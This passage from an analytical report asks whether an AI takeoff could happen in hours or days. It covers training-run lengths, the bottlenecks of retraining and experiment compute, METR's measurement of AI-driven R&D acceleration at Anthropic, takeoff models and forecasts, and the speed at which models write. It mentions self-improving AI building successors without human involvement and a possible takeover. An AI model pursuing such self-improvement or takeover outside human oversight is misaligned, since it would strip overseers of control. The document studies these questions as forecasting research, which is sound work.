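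| | 200,000 H100s | Colossus 2 | Five developers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per day | 6.9 × 10^24 | 5.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Time for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 72 days | 9.8 days | 2.4 days |
| Further gain needed for one day | 72-fold | 9.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Further gain needed for one hour | about 1,700-fold | about 235-fold | about 57-fold |

Five competing companies are unlikely to pool their chips, which are spread over many sites. Even Colossus 2 has several users. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. But these chips do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so a run that could use it throughout would take about half as long.

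### Why runs take months

Developers have mostly used new hardware to train larger models. Training compute for the most advanced language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold in about 17 months. A run ten times as large as Grok 4's would occupy Colossus 2 for 98 days. Epoch AI finds that the length of the longest runs has also been growing, by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

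Progress in algorithms and hardware limits how long a training run is worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more computing time *T* but means using older methods and hardware. If these improve at a rate *g*, the value of the run is proportional to *T*e^(−*gT*), which is highest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing per dollar grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. So *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 per year, and the best length for a training run is about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median estimate.

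Faster progress makes shorter training runs worthwhile. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every month, the best length for a run would be about six weeks. A one-day run would be best only if methods improved about 2.7-fold every day, roughly 330 times the present rate. A developer might still choose a short run for other reasons, such as getting a modest improvement quickly.

New hardware would take too long to help during a takeoff of days. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months, and at that pace another 235-fold increase would take about four and a half years. Colossus 2 took almost eight months to go from land clearing to its first working cluster. Any gain within a day would have to come almost entirely from software or chips that already exist.

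Adding chips also speeds up training by less and less, because training adjusts the parameters in steps, and each step starts from the result of the last. If a run needed 100,000 steps, it could spend about a minute on each and finish in 72 days. To finish in an hour, it would have to complete each step in 36 milliseconds, including the time the chips need to exchange results.

### Improving a model without a full run

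Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training, which follows pretraining. Much of post-training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. Kourabi and Patel (2026) credit the growth of reinforcement learning with the major capability gains of the months before they wrote.

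OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier in 2025. This suggests that large improvements don't always require larger runs. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

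Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, Colossus 2 could do about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in a day, or 2.5 per cent of the compute in the Grok 4 run. Task length also sets a limit, because if each attempt at a research task takes an hour, the model can complete at most 24 successive rounds of attempts and updates in a day, however many attempts it makes in parallel.

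Changes to how a model is run can take effect at once. Engineers can store its parameters less precisely, which lets the same chips run more copies. A developer can also let the model work longer on each problem, or move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, so giving all of it to R&D would only roughly double the compute available for research. Improvements to the scaffold can be just as quick, but Ord expects them to run out soon unless the model itself improves.

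If a takeoff happens in hours, post-training seems the most likely source of a large gain in capability. But its recent successes came with large increases in compute over months, so we can't infer from them how much a developer could gain in an afternoon.

### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

Davidson's analysis of retraining starts from the point when AI systems have taken over all AI research. He estimates that software quality would then have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. This estimate leaves out the time needed for retraining.

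Developers can use better training methods to make a smarter model or to train an equally smart one faster. If training becomes twice as efficient, they can halve the length of a run without making the model worse. If five doublings of software would otherwise be enough to double the pace of progress, retraining raises the requirement to six, because one doubling goes into shortening the run. That delays the acceleration by only about 20 per cent. In an extreme case where one doubling would otherwise be enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, which is a much larger delay.

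This reasoning assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as research speeds up. Davidson built a simple model in which full automation comes suddenly, while runs are still long. Training the first AI takes 10^29 FLOP and 100 days, which would require about 20 clusters the size of Colossus 2 at 40 per cent utilisation. Afterwards, half of this compute goes into research and half into continually retraining the AI. Software progress starts at about ten times today's pace. The table shows how many months the model takes to reach infinite ability, which Davidson uses as a stand-in for the end of the explosion.

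| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Even the fastest case, in which every improvement takes effect immediately, lasts about 40 days. The first doubling of software takes about two weeks, and the later doublings together take somewhat longer. With the same rate of acceleration, a three-day explosion would need its first doubling in about 27 hours, and a twelve-hour explosion would need it in about four and a half hours. At Epoch AI's estimate of threefold progress a year, one doubling now takes nearly eight months.

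Davidson describes this work as a rough research note, and some of its figures conflict. After 200 days, effective training compute is up 100-fold according to the text but 13-fold according to the table. He concludes that retraining makes an explosion in under ten months unlikely, unless training runs become shorter beforehand or post-training and inference bring large gains. His model leaves out those gains, which he says could allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

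### The compute bottleneck

Most of the compute in AI research goes into work other than final training runs. Developers also test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. They found shares of 12.3 per cent for Z.ai and 22.6 per cent for MiniMax, using disclosures from the two Chinese companies, which had just gone public.

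These shares allow a rough estimate of the chip time needed for a whole round of development. If the final run takes 72 days on 200,000 H100s and makes up 9.6 per cent of the total, the whole round would occupy those chips for about two years. On Colossus 2 it would take about 100 days, or about 43 days if the final run's share of the total were the same as MiniMax's. A single round may need less, because a company's R&D also covers work on other models.

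An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person doesn't make these calculations finish any sooner. Whether this holds up research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard economic formula for research effort:

*F* = (*γK*^*s* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

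Here *K* is research compute, *L* is research labour, whether human or AI, and *γ* (gamma) sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company minimising its costs will increase its compute per worker by *σ* per cent.

The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but compute stays the same, assuming that *γ* is 0.5 and labour and compute start out equal.

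| Elasticity *σ* | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 16 | about 325 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | no limit |

If *σ* is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and a fixed amount of compute limits research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research went on. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves. If *σ* is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and fixed compute does not limit research in this way, but an explosion still requires *λ* to be larger than *β*.

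An elasticity slightly below 1 limits the speed-up but still allows a large one. In the table, an elasticity of 0.89 limits the increase in research effort to about 325-fold. Even with unlimited AI researchers, ten years of research would then take at least 11 days, which is slow for a takeoff in hours but still extremely fast.

### Opposite results from the same data

Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from the choices of four AI developers: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. This gave them 27 observations, one per company per year. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the cost of labour relative to compute. Their wage data came from financial statements, job postings and other sources, and their compute prices from chip rental rates.

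The first version of their model measures research compute in FLOP and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute. The second version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. It gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more of these large experiments.

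The results differ because the price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages, but the largest models grew so much that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies bought far more compute per employee as it got cheaper, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. They also spent more on experiments at the largest scale even as these got more expensive, which suggests they had no good alternative.

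The second version's estimates stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every test that Whitfill and Wu ran. The first version's estimate was less stable. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold, unlike the original estimate.

Neither version has good data on research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. If the true ratio was constant, using the wrong one would have little effect on the estimates. But if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong because it effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

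Their data also show how companies adjusted over years, when they could hire people, redesign experiments and build better tools. Replacing compute with thinking is probably harder within a single day. But the data come from human researchers, and a much more capable AI might find ways to skip experiments that they needed.

Later work leaves the question open. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude that there may be ways around both long training runs and expensive experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour and the compute for experiments, inference and training as possible bottlenecks, depending on how easily one can substitute for another. Tadepalli leaves a full treatment of experimental compute to future research.

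### Can an AI skip the experiments?

The simplest objection to a takeoff in hours is that science doesn't work that fast. Researchers learn which ideas work by trying them, and many ideas fail for unexpected reasons. Getting the parts of a complex system to work together also takes trial and error. At the start of a takeoff, the AI doing this work is only about as capable as a person, so it would need trial and error too.

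The best reply is that there may be a large overhang of undiscovered improvements, and that an AI might need few experiments to find them. Some overhang must exist if algorithms keep improving. At a threefold improvement per year, training becomes about 80 times as efficient in four years. Today's methods would have made far better use of the computers of four years ago, and the methods of 2030 may do the same for today's computers. If an AI could work out four years' worth of these methods at once, it could finish what is now a 72-day training run in about a day.

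This would only get the AI an equally good model in less time. As Davidson's analysis shows, it can use each efficiency gain either to shorten the run or to improve the model. To also increase effective training compute tenfold, it would need a total efficiency gain of about 720-fold, or about six years of progress at the present rate. For a one-hour run, the same increase would require about nine years of progress.

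There is some evidence that knowing what works saves a lot of experimenting. Denain and Wu point out that if exploration accounts for most of the cost, a company that learns from the leaders could match their results for much less. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not. An AI that always knew which ideas would work could skip exploration and do only the final run. If final runs took the same share of compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, this would cut total compute about tenfold.

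Competition makes an easily found overhang less likely. AI developers spend billions of dollars looking for efficiency gains, and they have little reason to leave a promising system on a small part of their hardware. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose algorithmic improvements cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. A developer would need about 430 such gains in a row to shorten a run 72-fold. A more capable AI might still make larger gains by finding a better approach instead of tuning the existing one.

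Small experiments are the most promising way to save time. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of a full run, they can do a thousand times as many. The table shows how many such experiments would fit into a day or an hour if the full run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the cluster does nothing else.

| Size of experiment | Per day on 200,000 H100s | Per day on Colossus 2 | Per hour on Colossus 2 |
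|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 0.014 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 1/100 | 1.4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 1/1,000 | 14 | 102 | 4 |
| 1/10,000 | 138 | 1,020 | 42 |

An AI could learn a lot from a hundred well-chosen experiments in a day. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and the AI can only be sure by trying them at a larger scale. A better theory of how models behave as they grow would let it rely on smaller tests. If AI systems got steadily better at predicting large models' behavior from small tests, the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second version would ease without any new chips.

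For the overhang to allow a takeoff in hours, the missing improvements would have to be very large, and an AI of about human ability would have to find them from existing results and perhaps a few dozen small experiments. The improvements would also have to work at full scale almost the first time. Most importantly, the AI would have to add them to its existing model through better inference, new software or a few hours of further training. If they required a new model of Grok 4's size, training it on Colossus 2 within an hour would take a further 235-fold gain in efficiency.

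## How fast AI progress is now, and what takeoff models predict

Developers already use AI to help improve AI, so researchers can begin to measure the speed-up that earlier writers had to assume. The most detailed measurement comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. From mid-August to late October 2026, it examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also considered factors of 1.3 and 3 plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success.

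### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, shows the scores of Anthropic's models rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since. The later rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

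Index points are hard to interpret, but they can be roughly converted into the length of task a model can handle. METR's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in 80 per cent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The writer Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five points on Epoch's index have corresponded to one doubling of this horizon, and he uses the relationship to criticise forecasts. If the same holds for Anthropic's index, 15 points a year means the horizon doubles every four months, and 29 points a year means it doubles about every two months.

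To find the cause of the acceleration, METR examined changes in training compute, staff numbers, data and algorithms, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Progress was then about 1.9 times as fast as before, and 80 per cent of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

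Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. They calculate that a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 puts reality five months ahead of that scenario. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up this large by November.

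### How much the estimate depends on METR's choices

The confidence interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable choices, such as how to estimate the difficulty of the tests, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

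Naam suggests that Anthropic sped up largely because it was catching up with the leading developers. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If so, less of the acceleration could be due to AI. METR's figure of 80 per cent is itself a guess.

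There is also evidence that progress sped up earlier across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can therefore speed up progress even if AI does little of the research behind it.

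METR gave several reasons why its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

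Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he defends the redactions by saying that the information is commercially sensitive, and that it could show other developers how to go faster, which would add to the risks that concern METR. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. McCandlish's second reason is serious, but the redactions still leave outsiders to take the most important measurement in this field largely on trust.

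### The laboratories' own figures

AI developers publish many other figures about AI-led research, some much larger than METR's. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double the estimate staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

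METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had raised similar doubts about an earlier survey in which staff reported a fourfold gain. It asked what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for drawing conclusions from a survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

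Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they have their own drawbacks. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies each researcher's total output more than doubled, if a line of code is still worth as much. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

The laboratories also report a 52-fold speed-up of training code. How much this speeds up research depends on how much of a project's time is spent running that code. If it took up half the time, a 52-fold speed-up would make the whole project less than twice as fast.

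Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and staff told METR that most of the acceleration comes from AI assisting researchers. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases, but he gave no comparable factor.

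A twelvefold gain in productivity can be compatible with a twofold gain in the pace of progress. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from growth in compute, which AI assistance leaves unchanged, and the other half from research. Suppose also that the exponent *λ* in Jones's equation is 0.5, so research progress grows with the square root of research labour. Twelve times as much labour would then make research about 3.5 times as fast and overall progress about 2.2 times as fast. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast would take nearly six times as much labour. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why METR had expected a large overall acceleration to be difficult to achieve.

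Anthropic's conclusion was more cautious than METR's. In September, it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report released with the model that month, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 times is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic has not released.

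The figures differ partly because METR had more recent data. A doubling of the rate of progress is also different from a doubling caused by AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the effect of AI is still short of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its safety policy. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration.

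### Slower progress on real research tasks

Naam's main objection is to the tests. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI systems succeed at tasks that staff give them in the course of work. Naam estimates that the systems succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear instructions, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from benchmark scores are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

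Part of this gap exists because METR measures a task by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and someone who knows the particular code may need only a tenth as long. Naam attributes the remaining three- or fourfold gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmark designers avoid because they need tasks with clear answers.

Naam finds that the gap is widening. From June to October 2026, the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or the trend in METR's benchmark would predict. A constant gap would matter little if progress were exponential, because even a hundredfold shortfall is only about seven doublings, or just over two years at one doubling every four months.

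Both Naam and METR could be right. An AI that is reliable for only 16 minutes can still save researchers a lot of time if they give it many short tasks and check the results. A company could therefore double its pace of progress with AI that is far from able to run a research project. A takeoff in days needs AI that works without people, because people cannot check a month's research every few hours. Success on long, poorly specified tasks is a more relevant measure of that ability, and Naam's data give reason to doubt that AI is close to it.

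### When the feedback sustains itself

Even if AI speeds up research, the pace may not keep increasing. AI might make research twice as fast and then keep it at that pace, much as better software tools have helped programmers before. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that some experts at a July 2025 workshop took this view, regarding AI for research as an ordinary extension of existing tools, while others expected it to lead to full automation.

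*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself, according to METR's *Notes*. Tadepalli explains that Cunningham and colleagues separate capability from efficiency, as he does, but focus on measuring elasticities directly, whereas he derives them from a model of individual research tasks. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 per cent.

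Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by *a* per cent, and that a 1 per cent increase in the total research done so far improves AI by *b* per cent. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if *ab* is greater than 1, the same threshold as before. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4, for example, *ab* is 0.8, so the feedback is substantial but too weak to keep progress accelerating.

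METR's data are mostly evidence about *a*. They suggest that improvements in AI are now noticeably raising research output at Anthropic, which was uncertain a year earlier. They do not show whether *ab* is above 1, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period and AI was taking over tasks from people. Acceleration from taking over tasks could end once AI has taken over all the tasks it can do.

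Tadepalli finds that measuring the rate of progress in algorithmic efficiency would help most. Of the fifth of his simulations with the slowest progress, none led to an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, but published estimates of it differ tenfold. METR saw Anthropic's historical data on algorithmic efficiency, so Anthropic may already hold much of the evidence needed to improve the forecast.

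METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Even if there is no bottleneck at twice the old speed, there might still be one at a thousand times that speed, when the waiting times for training and experiments would matter far more.

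### How long a takeoff lasts in the models

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress in months. Their predictions are hard to compare because each model has its own start and end points.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff from the point when AI could do 20 per cent of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could do all of them. In this model, AI needs more effective compute to take over each further share of the tasks, and as it takes them over, it speeds up research on hardware and algorithms. Davidson's median estimate for the length of this period was about three years.

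Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), start their model later, when AI already does all AI research. They hold compute constant and ask how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year. They think an explosion would probably compress more than three years of progress into less than a year, but is unlikely to compress more than ten.

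The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* (2025) begins with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the programming at an AI company better and faster than its best engineers, and ends with superintelligence about a year later. It estimates how much AI speeds up research at each stage, from 5-fold for the superhuman coder to about 2,000-fold for a superintelligence. At 2,000-fold, ten years of progress would take less than two days. But the forecast reaches that speed only at the end, after slower stages that take most of the year.

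The AI Futures update of November 2026 uses two newer milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly an AI that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose. The second is a "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task. The update also applies a simple model by Davidson to the current pace of progress.

| Model | Start | End | Length | Main assumptions |
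|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | median about three years | more effective compute steadily automates more tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI does all AI research | progress from the software explosion runs out | probably more than three years of progress in under one year | compute stays fixed |
| *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | superhuman coder | superintelligence | about one year | speed-up rises from 5 to about 2,000 |
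| AI Futures update | superhuman AI researcher | AI better than top experts at virtually every task | no median length given | METR's estimates are right and nobody deliberately slows down |
| Davidson's simple model in that update | pace of late 2026 | superintelligence | about one year | software progress can sustain its own acceleration |

None of these models predicts that the whole takeoff will take days. The shortest takeoffs they predict last about a year, though the *AI 2027* forecast would give a much shorter one with a later starting point. The three-year estimate is longer than the one-year estimate partly because it starts from an AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, which is much less advanced than a superhuman coder.

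The models also share a weakness, because they derive the later stages of takeoff from assumptions about how research speeds up, and nobody has observed research going even five times as fast. Davidson's work on retraining showed that the result depends strongly on the returns to research and the length of training runs. An error in these inputs would change the result by more than the models differ from each other.

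### A date is not a duration

Much of the discussion after METR's report was about when a takeoff would start. Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland's median was previously about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of one arriving before 2029.

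One of their methods extrapolates "research taste", the ability to choose which ideas are worth trying, and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the rise in self-reported productivity and gives mid-2028. A third uses Anthropic's figures on the share of research at each level of automation and gives late 2027. In their full model, the cases that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 have a median of February 2027, but the median is later if the speed-up in May was only 1.2-fold.

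Most of these methods depend on Anthropic's data, so they agree more closely than one might expect of independent evidence. If Anthropic's recent progress overstates the trend, several of the forecasts will be too early. thezvi accepts much of the evidence but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

Other forecasts are later. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, estimates at least a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In February 2026, Kwa's simplified version of the AI Futures model predicted that AI would automate 99 per cent of AI research in about 2032. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a later median of 2047.

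The later dates deserve as much attention as those from the AI Futures Project. Kwa's model and the survey came before the November data, so neither reflects METR's measurement. But forecasters had seen impressive benchmark results before, and Naam's data show how far practical ability can lag behind such results. If that gap keeps widening, a date of 2032 or later would be easier to defend than 2027.

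Clark forecasts only a starting date. If an AI first becomes able to build its successor in December 2028, building it could then take a day or a year. The AI Futures forecasts give some indication of length because they cover two milestones, a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that beats top experts at virtually every task. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of the second arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If the first arrived in February 2027 and the second in December, they would be ten months apart. Paul Christiano's forecast is also in months. In 2018 he argued that takeoff would be gradual, but he now warns of very rapid progress and a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months.

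An early start could even make a takeoff longer. If AI takes over research while training runs still last months and compute is scarce, the first rounds of improvement will be slow. If AI takes over later, there might be much more compute and more unused improvements, which would allow faster growth.

### From a factor of two to a factor of thousands

Ten years of progress takes five years at twice the old pace, and three years and four months at three times the pace, the top of METR's plausible range. A one-day takeoff, with ten years of progress in one day, would need a 3,650-fold speed-up, about 1,800 times the measured twofold speed-up.

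Whether a trend could close this gap depends heavily on how one extends it. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress to 1.2 times the old pace in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November. The extra speed from AI rose from 0.2 to 0.7 times the old pace, or 3.5-fold in six months. One can extend this exponentially, with the extra speed growing 3.5-fold every six months, or linearly, with it rising by 0.5 each time. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used the exponential method for the productivity of programmers in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The table shows the speeds each method gives and how long ten years of progress would take at each speed.

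| Date | Speed-up with exponential growth | Ten years of progress at that speed | Speed-up with linear growth | Ten years of progress at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 1.7 | 5.9 years | 1.7 | 5.9 years |
| November 2027 | 9.6 | 12.5 months | 2.7 | 3.7 years |
| November 2028 | 106 | 34 days | 3.7 | 2.7 years |
| November 2029 | about 1,290 | 2.8 days | 4.7 | 2.1 years |

Two data points fit both trends equally well, and each point is uncertain. On the exponential trend, AI would make ten years' worth of progress every few days, but only after about three years. By November 2029, it would have made more than 500 years' worth of progress at the old pace. If human-level AI and AI far beyond it were ten years apart at that pace, AI would have covered that distance long before then.

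In the exponential case, the first ten years' worth of progress after November 2026 would take about 17 months, and the next ten years' worth about three and a half months. The whole takeoff could fit into a few days only if AI reached human level near the end of this curve. But then AI that is still below human level would have to make research more than a thousand times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption behind the curve.

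Progress could also be faster than the trend suggests. People are still involved in almost all AI research, and the work cannot go much faster than they can direct and check it. That limit disappears when AI takes over their last tasks. Forethought argues that soon afterwards a developer could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today, so the speed-up might jump instead of rising steadily. The limits on training and experiments would still apply.

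If Yudkowsky is right that an AI could suddenly find a much better way to build AI, progress might look smooth until that happened, so current data, including the factor of two measured at Anthropic, would be little evidence for or against such a jump. The Anthropic figure does show that the process people can now observe is about a thousand times too slow for a takeoff in a day.

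## How much thinking and planning fits into an hour

Suppose an AI far beyond human ability exists, however long it took to develop. It has to work out a decisive plan before it can carry one out. How much thinking it can do in an hour depends on its serial speed, meaning how quickly one copy gets from one reasoning step to the next, and on how many copies can work in parallel. A million copies that each think for an hour do 114 years of thinking between them, but none of them can follow a line of reasoning that takes longer than an hour.

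### How fast current models write

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, developers used to consider 10 tokens per second fast enough because people read at roughly that speed. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 52.8 tokens per second, and the model also has a fast mode about 2.5 times as quick. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* puts the Chinese company DeepSeek's largest model at 78.1. In February 2026 OpenAI claimed 1,000 tokens per second for a new coding model, though Willison (2026) found its speed more interesting than its quality.

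The table converts these speeds into words, assuming a token is about three quarters of an English word and a person types 40 words a minute.

| Model | Tokens per second | Words in an hour | Compared with reading at 10 tokens per second | Compared with typing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 143,000 | 5 times | 59 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 211,000 | 8 times | 88 times |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 356,000 | 13 times | about 150 times |
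| OpenAI's coding model (claimed) | 1,000 | 2.7 million | 100 times | about 1,100 times |

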